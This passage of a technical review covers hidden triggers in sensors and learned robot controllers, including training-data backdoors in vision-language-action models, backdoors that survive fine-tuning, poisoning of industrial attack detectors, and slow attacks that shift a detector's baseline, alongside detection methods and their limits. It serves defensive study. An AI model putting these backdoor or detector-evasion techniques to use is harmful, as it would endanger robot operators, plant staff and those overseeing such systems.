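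None of the 14 sensors triggered by accident, but the tests were short. The light sensors ran for 72 hours without a false trigger, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a rate of one a day. The infrared sensor watched an office doorway for four hours. The tilt sensors have at most seven and a half minutes of recorded testing each. These results show that the trojans would go unnoticed in an acceptance test, but not that they could stay hidden through months of service near engines, radios and other machines.

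Wang and colleagues simulated the consequences for a car and an aircraft. They connected the altered brake-pedal sensor to a driving simulator. With the clean sensor, the car stopped in front of an obstacle. After the trigger, the sensor reported no pressure on the pedal, and the car hit the obstacle. In the aircraft simulation, they supplied a tilt reading that was wrong by 30°. The flight controller rolled the aircraft to the right to correct the apparent tilt, and the aircraft lost altitude. The researchers mention no second sensor in either simulation that could have contradicted the false reading, and they don't describe either controller as learned.

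The trojans were laboratory prototypes, mostly built on separate circuit boards and wired to off-the-shelf sensors. The researchers also built one into a microphone module, where it took up about 6 by 2 millimetres. As support for the threat, they cite earlier work on digital hardware trojans, backdoors in neural networks and supply-chain attacks, but they do not report finding a sensor trojan in a product in use. Their work is evidence that sensor trojans are feasible, but it does not show how often a buyer might receive one.

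### Inspecting the part

Functional testing comes first because most buyers already do some of it. Wang and colleagues propose extending it to unusual strengths and frequencies, and to kinds of energy the sensor isn't meant to measure. The physical-effect trojan is the subtler design, but these tests should work better against it because it has no timer. A sweep that reaches the right frequency with enough power will disturb the reading at once. The inspector may not recognise the disturbance as sabotage, since many untouched sensors also respond to the wrong kind of energy. Wang and colleagues expect analysts to blame a manufacturing defect or cheap parts. But a thermometer that reads 27 °C too high near a radio transmitter should fail the inspection whatever the cause.

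Such a sweep can miss the logic trojan if the trojan responds only after a delay. Suppose an inspector tries four kinds of energy, 1,000 frequencies and five strengths, for a total of 20,000 settings. At one second each, the sweep takes five and a half hours. If the trojan responds only after five seconds, the inspector has to hold each setting that long, and the sweep takes 28 hours per sensor. If the trigger is two settings in a particular order, there are 400 million pairs to try, which would take more than a century at ten seconds per pair.

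Electrical inspection, by contrast, is more likely to reveal the logic trojan than the physical-effect trojan. Every working circuit gives off faint electromagnetic radiation, and added circuitry changes the pattern. Software can group parts by their patterns and pick out the outliers. The logic trojan adds 11 to 15 components, so it may show up, although its monitoring circuit draws little power before it is triggered. The physical-effect trojan adds at most one component, and Wang and colleagues expect the change in its radiation to be negligible.

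An impedance test measures how the circuit opposes an alternating current and compares the result with that of a trusted reference part. The logic trojan's extra components may shift this measurement too. The impedance changes again when the trojan activates and switches the signal path, so a monitor that keeps measuring in service could detect it then. A trojan that consists only of a longer wire would be hard to detect this way. These conclusions about radiation and impedance are based on reasoning about the circuit design, and Wang and colleagues report no measurements of either method on their prototypes.

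Measuring power consumption might also help reveal trojans. In tests by Wang and colleagues under identical conditions, the two tilt sensors with physical-effect trojans differed from clean ones by about 16% in power consumption, far more than in noise, drift or response time. Wang and colleagues discount this difference because a sensor's power use varies with what it is measuring, and a microphone can draw more than twice as much power in sound as in silence. But an inspector can hold the conditions constant, as they did. Whether a 16% difference would be detectable under those conditions depends on how much clean sensors of the same model differ from one another. The check would also miss the altered thermometer, whose power consumption changed by only 0.6%.

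Shielding can keep the trigger from reaching a sensor, though it doesn't reveal a trojan. A metal case blocks radio energy, an opaque cover blocks lasers, and foam absorbs sound. This works against both designs, even when no one knows which parts are altered. But a sensor has to stay open to whatever it measures, so a designer can put a thermometer in a dark metal box but can't block sound from a microphone or light from a light sensor.

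### Where a trusted reference comes from

Comparing parts within a delivery only works if some of them are clean. If the attacker altered the whole batch, every part has the same radiation pattern and impedance, and the comparison reveals nothing. Inspectors then need a reference from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

The right reference for checking a sensor depends on when the attacker acted. If a factory altered the chip, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing it with the trusted design file. If someone on the design team altered it, the design file is corrupt too, and the chip must be compared with an independent model of how the sensor should behave. Wang and colleagues point out that no such model exists when one party controls both the alteration and the reference material. An assembler or repair technician acts after the factory's inspections, so a clean factory report can't rule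 out tampering at that stage.

To detect tampering during maintenance, the owner can measure the sensor on delivery and compare that reference with new measurements after every repair. This compares the part with itself, so variation between parts doesn't affect the result. It will not find a trojan that was present at delivery. Comparison with parts from an independent supplier can help with that, but two suppliers' sensors may differ for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the changes from a physical-effect trojan can fall within the normal tolerance.

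An inspector can also take a few parts apart. This works best if the whole batch was altered, because any part will then contain the trojan. If only 5% of the parts were altered, the inspector has to open 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered part. If a technician altered a single sensor in a single robot, sampling is pointless. The inspector must also recognise the alteration, which is easier if it added a dozen components than if it changed the value of one resistor.

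### How training data plants a backdoor

A learned controller can have a hidden trigger even if every sensor is clean. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) traces the idea to 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed how to train an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing a small pattern of pixels but works normally on other pictures.

Most VLA models learn by imitation. Li and colleagues describe the training as adjusting the model until it assigns a high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations. An attacker who can add to the recordings includes some in which the trigger is present and the action is wrong. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the resulting objective as a sum of two errors:

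*L* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + λ E[ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*\*)]

In the first term, *x* is a clean input and *y* is the correct action. In the second, *x*′ is an input that contains the trigger and *y*\* is the action the attacker wants. The function ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the target, E is the average over the recordings, and λ sets the weight of the poisoned ones. The two terms hardly conflict because they concern different inputs, so the model can make both errors small by taking the attacker's action when the trigger is present and the correct action otherwise.

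Researchers have also planted backdoors in controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with agents whose trigger is a sequence of actions by an adversary in the same environment, rather than a mark in an image.

For VLA models, Li and colleagues list seven training-time attacks from 2025 and 2026. BadVLA disrupts the robot's task when a visual trigger appears. DropVLA activates only when a visual mark appears and the instruction contains a particular word. GoBA uses a physical object as the trigger and makes the robot pursue a goal chosen by the attacker. Clean-Action leaves the action labels in the poisoned recordings unaltered, so searching the training data for wrong labels would not reveal the attack.

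Such attacks don't always carry over to another model. Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced four of them on SmolVLA, a small VLA model, using recordings of a robot arm sorting cubes and moving objects. BadVLA poisoned 20% of the demonstrations and succeeded on 82% of triggered test frames in one task but only 38% in the other. SilentDrift, which hides a smooth deviation inside a chunk of actions, poisoned 2% and never succeeded. These results suggest that the fraction of poisoned recordings an attacker needs varies a good deal, though Li and colleagues warn that a small fraction can be enough. An attacker who needs a fifth of the data has to control a major contributor or the training process.

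### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Most robot operators don't train a VLA model from scratch. They download a base model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own recordings. If the base model has a backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data often erases it. Zhou and colleagues planted BadVLA's backdoor in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. Afterwards, the trigger reduced the model's success rate by only 32% of its normal value.

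Zhou and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning almost intact if it is confined to the parts of a vision-language-action model that process images and language. Those parts change 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the parts that produce actions. The trigger was an ordinary blue mug. In simulation, the fine-tuned OpenVLA completed between 92% and 98% of its tasks without the mug in view, and between 0% and 5.4% with it. When the researchers spread the backdoor over the whole model instead, the trigger lowered the success rate after fine-tuning by only 42% of its normal level.

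They also tested the attack on a real robot arm and report an average attack success of 79.8%. This figure measures the drop in task completion relative to normal performance, which was already low. The clean model completed only 29% of the real tasks, and the backdoored model completed 28% without the mug and about 5% with it. Because any failed task counts as a success for the attacker, the figure doesn't show that the mug made the robot do anything in particular.

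Simple countermeasures had little effect in simulation. The attack success rate was still 87.5% after heavy image compression, 91.5% after adding noise, and 90.4% after resetting a fifth of the model's modules. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future audits might look for modules that stay unusually static during fine-tuning. But they chose those modules because the modules also stay static in a clean model, so a lack of change would not by itself be suspicious.

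### When a truthful reading is the trigger

The camera in the mug experiment correctly showed a blue mug on the table, and a second camera, a lidar or a person in the room would have confirmed it. A verifier who checks only whether the readings match the world will therefore find nothing wrong.

In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of a robot arm's joints at the start of a task. The attacker poisons the training data without needing to know the model's design, and later has to get the arm into the right starting position. *State Backdoor* argues that this is realistic because technicians routinely reset the joints during calibration and maintenance. The joint sensors report the starting position correctly, so comparing them with a camera would only confirm the reading.

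Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced this attack too, and it succeeded on 86% of triggered frames in the sorting task and 74% in the other. The model was 99% accurate on clean frames. STRIP, a detector that perturbs the input and measures how the output varies, missed the backdoor in both tasks. Two behavioural tests flagged it. One looked for a shift in the distribution of the robot's actions, and the other repeated the triggered input to see whether the bad action recurred. The repetition test needs an input that already contains the trigger, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to inspecting a model before use. Syeda and Elmahallawy also built backdoors with a second condition that can keep the payload inactive even when the trigger is present, so a test that includes the trigger can still miss the backdoor.

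### Searching for a trigger

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can put different objects in front of the robot and see whether its performance collapses. This works better when the robot is normally reliable. If one of 1,000 household objects is the trigger and the robot normally succeeds 95% of the time, three trials with each object are enough, because the robot would fail all three by chance with only one harmless object in 8,000. If it normally succeeds 28% of the time, as Zhou and colleagues' real arm did, it would fail even ten trials in a row by chance with about 36 of the 1,000 objects. A trigger that combines an object with a word, as DropVLA's does, multiplies the number of trials needed.

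*Plan2Cleanse* replaces blind trials with a planning algorithm that uses as few simulated runs as possible to search for sequences of adversary actions that make a reinforcement-learning agent earn low rewards. It counts any such sequence as a trigger, whether or not anyone planted it, so some may be ordinary weaknesses. A verifier would want to know about those as well. The method depends on a reward that reflects the harm. If the payload leaves the reward high, such as when the robot finishes its task but passes too close to a person, the reward cannot guide the search to the trigger.

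Other methods inspect the model itself. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors in AI models, worked on analysing a model's weights for signs of tampering and on "trigger inversion", which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model's responses. Over time, the programme moved from detection alone towards limiting the damage backdoors can do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detecting and removing backdoors is still difficult and recommends redundant defences.

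### Catching a backdoor as it activates

Inspection may miss a trigger, so the remaining option is to monitor the model for signs of one during use. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement-learning agents by measuring drift in the distribution of their actions and suppressing actions that look like a payload. *TMT* (2026) provides the most detailed comparison for VLA models, testing a new detector against ten others.

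TMT learns from runs without a trigger. One network learns what the model's inputs normally look like once encoded as lists of numbers, given the previous input. A second network learns how each layer of the model normally transforms the previous layer's output. Each network produces a residual, and the detector raises an alarm if either residual exceeds its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using only clean runs, so they need no example of the trigger.

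TMT was tested on OpenVLA-OFT with three backdoors. In the harder test, the robot performed tasks other than the three simulated ones the detector had learned from, while in the easier test the detector had learned from all the tasks.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs caught, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Triggered runs caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
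| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83% | 8.6% | 95% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 74% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

GoBA is difficult to detect because the robot's movements look purposeful. It approaches an object, grips it and puts it down, and only the choice of object is wrong. No other detector performed nearly as well on new tasks. The next best flagged 43% of the triggered runs and 43% of the clean runs. STRIP ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but its threshold had been set on the familiar tasks and was wrong for the new ones, so it caught only 4% of the triggered runs.

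TMT's figures for new tasks also depend on the favourable assumption that an attacker has already triggered a run on a familiar task and set off the detector's first network. The detector chooses which layer its second network should watch only after such a run. This matters most for DropVLA, where the first network alone caught 15% of the triggered runs on new tasks.

TMT's alarm may also come too late. On new tasks, it came an average of 5.7 model calls after the trigger appeared. DropVLA makes the gripper open, so by then the robot may have dropped whatever it was holding. At a false alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 100 jobs a day would also stop unnecessarily eight or nine times.

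On a real robot arm with GoBA's backdoor, TMT detected every triggered run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler method that checks only whether the robot's own state looks familiar did equally well, which suggests that the real test was easier than the simulated one. With 30 runs per task, the true false-alarm rate could still be one in 20 clean runs.

The same researchers also tried to remove the backdoors by retraining each model to respond to a triggered scene as it had responded to the same scene without the trigger. Success in triggered runs rose from almost nothing to between 92% and 95.5%, and performance on clean runs changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The repair is promising, but it requires knowing the trigger, because the retraining uses scenes that contain it.

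### A backdoor in the detector

An attacker can poison a learned detector's training data instead of the controller's. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on simulated data from a water distribution network. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal readings and then reconstruct them accurately. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests an attack.

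The detector receives the sensor readings and the on-or-off states of the network's 12 pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of states, 4,008 never occurred in the training data. The researchers inserted one of these missing combinations into some of the normal training records, and the autoencoder learned to treat it as a sign of normality. An attacker can later hide an attack by reporting that combination to the detector, without knowing in advance how the attack will change the sensor readings.

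Across 14 attacks on the water network, the original detector flagged 58% of the attack records on average. The most effective backdoor, when triggered, reduced this to 19%. The detector then completely missed two attacks that it had previously flagged about a third of the time, but it still flagged more than 80% of the records in two others. An attacker who could reach only one of the plant's local controllers, and so could falsify only a few of the states, reduced the average from 58% to 52%.

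An acceptance test might have revealed a problem. On ordinary test data without the trigger, the share of attacks detected fell from 60% to about 47%, a drop that a buyer could have seen by comparing the detector with a trusted earlier version. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which Walita and colleagues regard as a small change, but most of the records contain no attack, so accuracy depends little on how many attacks the detector catches.

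A simple rule outside the neural network would also block this trigger by raising an alarm whenever the pumps and valves report a combination that the plant never uses. The list of permitted combinations has to come from the plant's design or from records that the detector's supplier could not edit, because a list built from the poisoned training data would include the attacker's combination.

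## Building a baseline of normal readings and keeping it valid

A list of the pump and valve combinations that a plant uses is a crude baseline. It can reveal an impossible combination but not a tank level that is 60 millimetres too low. To detect an error like that, the verifier needs a baseline that predicts numerical values. The predictions can come from the physics of the machine, recordings of normal operation, or both.

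### Equations that predict the next reading

If the verifier has only the sensor readings, the simplest choice is an autoregressive model, which predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last *N*:

ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + Σ αᵢ *y*ₖ₊₁₋ᵢ, with *i* running from 1 to *N*

To fit the model, the verifier chooses the weights α that minimise the squared residuals on normal data. A larger *N* captures more history but may also fit noise. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) mentions Akaike's information criterion, which penalises every extra weight, as a way to choose *N*. With *N* = 2 and weights of 2 and −1, the model continues a straight line, so if a tank's level was 500 and then 520 millimetres, it predicts 540.

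This prediction goes wrong as soon as the controller closes the intake valve. The level stays at 520, and the residual is 20 millimetres without any attack. An attacker who reports 540 at that moment matches the prediction exactly. A linear state-space model handles this case better because it includes the controller's commands *u*:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + εₖ

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *Du*ₖ + *e*ₖ

Here *x* is the state of the machine, which may include quantities that no sensor measures. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how commands change it, and *C* how it appears in the readings. *D* is usually zero because commands take time to have an effect. ε is random disturbance, and *e* is sensor noise. To predict a reading, the verifier's software estimates the next state from the current reading and command, then multiplies that estimate by *C*.

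For a water tank, the model follows from physics. The volume of water changes by the inflow minus the outflow, so over one-second steps the level *h* is

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*Q*ᵢₙ − *Q*ₒᵤₜ) / Area

This is a state-space model in which the level is the state, *A* and *C* are 1, and *B* contains 1/Area and −1/Area. Suppose the tank's base measures 1.5 square metres, water enters at 30 litres a minute and the outlet is shut. The level should rise by 20 millimetres a minute. If it started at 500 millimetres, it should reach 700 after ten minutes, so a sensor reading of 640 gives a residual of 60 millimetres. But if the model restarts from the reported level every second, the same error appears as 600 residuals of 0.1 millimetres each, and only an alarm rule that adds them up will detect it.

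Other processes are too complicated to model this way. For the acid dosing in their water treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues first estimated from records that the pH begins to fall 35 time steps after the pump starts and to rise 20 steps after it stops. This simple model detected crude attacks. They then tested larger models against an attacker who always stays below the alarm threshold. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 with the most detailed nonlinear model, but less than three minutes with two smaller models.

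An outsider may have to use an autoregressive model. Urbina and colleagues had only captured network traffic to work from at a large US water facility. Of the signals in that traffic, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% took a few discrete values, and 3.2% varied continuously. Urbina and colleagues fitted autoregressive models to the continuous signals. They found that models with commands perform better than models without them, and that an output-only model improves if it combines several related signals.

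### How a neural network produces a residual

A few matrices may not be enough to model a plant with dozens of interacting signals. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes using an autoencoder as the baseline instead. The developer cuts a recording of normal operation into short sequences, each containing every signal at several successive moments. The network compresses each sequence through a layer with fewer values than the input, then expands it to its original size. Because the network can't copy the whole input through the narrow layer, it has to rely on regularities in the data, such as a level that rises whenever a pump runs. Training adjusts the weights until the squared difference between input and output is small.

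In operation, the software passes the newest sequence of readings through the network and subtracts the network's reconstruction from it. Kravchik and colleagues define the residual at each moment as the largest absolute difference across all signals. However, a false reading may not produce a large residual.

A forecasting network works on the same principle, but its input stops before the reading it predicts. It might receive the last five observations and predict the next one.

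| Baseline | Data | Process knowledge | Computing | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Normal readings | Little | Very little | Needs no help from the operator |
| State-space, from physics | Commands and a few constants, such as a tank's area | A great deal | Very little | Covers states that nobody has recorded |
| State-space, fitted | Normal readings with matching commands | Some, such as typical delays | Little | Separates the machine from its controller |
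| Neural network | Long recordings of many signals | Little to build it, more to interpret an alarm | Seconds to hours of training, often on a graphics processor | Captures nonlinear relations among many signals |

Modelling the machine separately from its controller is especially useful when the controller is learned. An output-only model describes the behaviour of the two together, so if retraining makes the controller brake earlier or open valves more gently, normal readings change and the baseline no longer fits. A state-space model of the machine can stay the same because it takes the controller's commands as input.

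Some networks also need a lot of computation to run. Graph-based detectors represent sensors, controllers and actuators as linked nodes and weigh the influence of each link, so the computation grows with the number of links. In a densely connected system, doubling the number of components can quadruple it. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng and Nekouei, 2026) limits how many neighbours are weighed for each node and adds a summary of the whole system that takes less computation. For a heating and ventilation system with 1,536 nodes, this cut the delay by 89.3% with almost no loss of accuracy.

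### The SWaT, WADI and HAI recordings

Much of the evidence on industrial baselines comes from three public datasets. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe recording the first, SWaT, at a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They logged every sensor and actuator once a second and attacked the plant by altering data packets on its network. Of their 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single point. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) gives the total as 41 on its official page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Its page *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes the second dataset, WADI, which comes from a water distribution system.

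The third dataset, HAI, comes from South Korea. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest*, connected a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment unit through a power generation simulator. Some of their attacks change a command while trying to hold the related sensor reading at its earlier value. The HAI figures below describe version 21.03 and come from the maintainers' page, icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset*.

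| Dataset | Signals | Normal operation | Period with attacks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 36 |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 |
| HAI 21.03 | 78 | 352 hours | 112 hours | 50 |

SWaT's attacks are often easy to see. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the attackers usually did not hide the effects of their commands. Goh and colleagues report that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but *DAICS* (2020) gives a range of two minutes to nine hours. The longest attack strongly influences results that count individual records. SWaT and HAI also run on conventional industrial controllers, so they test whether a detector can identify false data, not how a learned controller would react to it.

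Shin and colleagues ran a contest on the HAI data in which 311 teams submitted results. Their own simple forecasting network came 156th, but the top seven teams all built on it. The researchers attribute the improvement mostly to how teams prepared the data and processed the prediction errors, and less to the choice of network.

### Contaminated training data

A baseline learned from recordings is reliable only to the extent that the recordings are normal. Attack data can end up among them if an engineer mislabels an attack, misjudges when it began, or merges the wrong files. An intruder can also alter the stored records. This contamination makes the detector more tolerant of abnormal readings all the time, without the trigger that a backdoor needs.

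Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how contaminated training data affected 11 detectors on SWaT. They contaminated the normal training data by adding random attack records, by adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or by adding noise to some of the normal records. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, and they ran each setting three times. They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attack records that the detector flags). The table gives F1 with clean training data and the largest loss in any of the 12 contaminated settings.

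| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 records | 0.88 | 0.44 | 140 s |
| Local outlier factor | Local density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 0.66 | 37 s |
| Angle-based | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.67 | 250 s |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one record | 0.87 | 0.30 | 117 s |
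| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.65 | 264 s |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.07 | 17 s |
| Principal components (PCA) | Error after a linear compression | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.5 s |
| Histogram | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.77 | 0.01 | 4 s |
| Cluster-based | Distance from groups of normal records | 0.75 | 0.18 | 7 s |
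| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.73 | 0.00 | 5 s |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.73 | 0.13 | 6 s |

Random attack records equal to 1% of the training data, the smallest dose, were enough to reverse the detectors' ranking. For most of the detectors, that dose is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of data. The LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to about 0.34. PCA still scored about 0.77 in its worst setting.

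Detectors that compare a reading with its closest training examples are easy to mislead, because if the training data contains even a few attack records, later attack records will resemble them. The experiment probably exaggerates this weakness, because the researchers split the data at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. The training set could therefore contain one second of an attack and the test set the next second of it. In practice, the contamination may come from a different attack than the one the detector later has to catch.

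The robust detectors also missed more attacks when trained on clean data. The isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean data. Added noise did little harm to any detector, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each signal's own, so the result does not cover a deliberate bias in one direction. Ozbek and colleagues also set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, which many plants don't have.

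### Drift

Normal behaviour changes as filters clog, parts wear and operators choose new settings. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which drift between two recordings of the same test plant made a detector trained on the older data useless.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, examined what drift does to five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They left the trained models alone and studied the reference, meaning the average μ and covariance Σ of each detector's residuals in normal training data. From these they computed a score for every residual *r*:

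*e* = ½ (*r* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*r* − μ)

The covariance records how much the residuals normally vary and which of them vary together. A deviation of 5 millimetres in one residual therefore counts for more if that residual usually stays within 1 millimetre than if it usually varies by 10.

Shi and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should flag about 1% of normal data. On SWaT's later recording, it flagged between 78% and 80% of normal timestamps for four of the five detectors. Three of those four still ranked attacks well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85, which is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if normal scores rise from around 2 to around 15 while attacks score 50, a threshold of 3 flags everything even though attacks still score higher than normal data.

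They then tried refitting the reference every hour to the residuals from a 12-hour window that had ended an hour earlier. A guarded version skipped the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores were unusually high, but allowed it again after 24 skipped updates. In the guarded version, the threshold also followed recent data. The last three columns show the alarms.

| Detector on SWaT | AUROC, original reference | AUROC, hourly updates | AUROC, guarded updates | Normal data flagged, original | Normal data flagged, guarded | Attack data caught, guarded |
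|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN (forecasts with a graph of sensors) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 80% | 1.3% | 35% |
| FuSAGNet (forecasts and reconstructs) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 79% | 1.4% | 71% |
| TranAD (reconstructs with a transformer) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 78% | 2.1% | 7% |
| NSIBF (neural process model with a filter) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 80% | 4.7% | 40% |
| GeCo (process model derived from normal data) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 5% |

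Updating the reference fixed the excessive false alarms but often caused many more missed attacks. GeCo had no drift problem, and updating reduced its performance almost to chance. One attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours and fills most of a 12-hour window, so the updated reference came to include the attack's readings as normal data.

On WADI, guarded updates raised the AUROC of GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD by 0.20 to 0.34, from roughly chance to almost 0.8. On HAI, they lowered AUROC slightly for all five detectors. Moving the threshold alone is sometimes enough. On SWaT, NSIBF detected 71% of attack data and flagged 3.3% of normal data when it kept its original reference and used a threshold that followed the last 12 hours. Both figures are better than those with its guarded reference.

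Shi and colleagues propose a screening rule for deciding when to update the reference without attack labels. It takes the median score in each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and compares the result with the value expected if the reference still fits. The operator keeps the reference if the result is below three times the expected value and tries an update if it is above ten times. Across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the rule averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. The rule used the complete recording, so an operator could not apply it in this form while the plant is running. It also performed poorly on short batches in a distillation plant, where results improved for only 5 of the 17 recordings it marked for updating.

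Replacing the model needs the same care, and better predictions of normal behaviour are not enough to justify an update. Shi and colleagues trained a small addition to GDN that reduced its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the original model caught 67% of the attack data. The new model caught 72% with the old reference but 50% with a reference refitted to the new model.

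### Rare but legitimate operating states

Even a clean and recent recording may omit states that are normal but rare. If a state occurs once every 90 days, a seven-day recording has about an 8% chance of including it. If the recording misses it, the detector will flag the next occurrence as an attack.

Goh and colleagues started recording SWaT with empty tanks, and the plant took five to six hours to settle. The full week of training data contains only one start-up, which is little for a model to learn from. The recording also began with 30 minutes of tank draining, which SUTD regards as maintenance and removed from a later version. That version is cleaner, but it has no examples of a tank draining for a detector to learn from. A physical model might not help either, because the tank level changed while the flow meters showed no water entering or leaving. The mass-balance equation would therefore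 produce a large residual during legitimate maintenance.

Recovery after an attack is another such state. Goh and colleagues describe a 12-minute attack on a tank whose readings took nearly two hours to stabilise. They labelled data by the start and end of each attack, so data from the recovery counts as normal. Some of the false alarms on SWaT may therefore have occurred while the plant was still recovering.

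To widen its coverage, the HAI dataset includes ten scheduled changes a day to the settings for pressure, water level, flow and temperature. The temperature setting still stayed close to 32 or 33, so the data are little help in judging readings from a plant running at 40. Similarly, a delivery robot's baseline recorded in summer doesn't include the legitimate wheel slip that occurs on ice.

The operator can deliberately record rare states and keep separate baselines for states such as start-up, draining and full production. Each extra baseline takes time to record and gives an attacker another kind of behaviour to imitate. The signal that selects the baseline also needs protection, because an attacker who can make it falsely report "maintenance" can select the most tolerant baseline.

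### How an updating baseline absorbs a slow attack

A baseline has to be updated as normal readings change, but updating it can let an attacker's false readings shift it. Suppose a flow meter normally reads 100 litres a minute, and a controller doses a chemical in proportion to the reading. The detector raises an alarm if a reading differs from the baseline by more than 10 litres a minute. An attacker who jumps straight to a false reading of 130, to cause a 30% overdose, triggers the alarm.

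Suppose the baseline is a moving average that moves a tenth of the way towards each accepted reading. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, write this kind of update as *c*′ = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*, where *c* is the baseline, *x* is the new reading and *n* is the effective length of the memory, here 10. Suppose also that the attacker always reports 10 more than the current baseline.

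| Reading number | Reported flow | Moving baseline before the reading | Residual, moving baseline | Residual, frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 111 | 101 | 10 | 11 (alarm) |
| 11 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 20 (alarm) |
| 21 | 130 | 120 | 10 | 30 (alarm) |

The frozen baseline detects the attack at the second reading, while the moving baseline accepts a value of 130 at the 21st. But if a new pump legitimately raises the flow to 112, the frozen baseline triggers an alarm at every reading from then on.

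A longer memory slows the attacker down. With *n* = 100, the attack takes 201 readings instead of 21. If the baseline averages every reading since installation, *n* keeps growing and each new reading counts for less. After 1,000 normal readings, the attacker would need about 6,400 false ones before the detector accepts 130, and about 53,600 before it accepts 150. Kloft and Laskov show that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with how far the baseline must move when all readings are kept, but only linearly when the memory has a fixed length. However, a baseline with a longer memory follows genuine changes just as slowly.

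Kloft and Laskov also prove that the attacker's total gain has a strict limit if the attacker supplies a small enough share of the data. This result suits a server that receives traffic from many users, but it doesn't help with a single falsified sensor, because the attacker supplies all of that sensor's readings.

Neural baselines can also learn to accept attacks. Kravchik and colleagues simulated gradual falsification of one sensor on SWaT data, with an autoencoder that retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The autoencoder still came to accept most of the attacks they tried, although lower alarm thresholds and longer input sequences made poisoning harder and defeated some attempts. An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), had found such a detector resilient to poisoning with all ten relevant SWaT attacks. The later result is a reason not to treat a few failed attempts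 as proof that a detector is safe.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A guarded update, like the one Shi and colleagues tested, stops learning when alarms become frequent. This keeps a sudden, obvious attack out of the baseline but doesn't stop the flow-meter attacker, who never raises an alarm. It can also block a necessary update, because ordinary drift raises alarms too. A time limit on the pause lets learning resume, but the baseline then absorbs any attack that outlasts the limit.

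The operator can limit gradual change by keeping the original baseline and letting the updated one move only a certain distance from it. The potential harm should determine that distance. If the process tolerates a flow error of 20 litres a minute and the alarm threshold is 10, the baseline may move by at most 10. The flow-meter attacker can then move the reading no further than 120 litres a minute. If legitimate drift exceeds the limit, someone has to set a new reference by hand.

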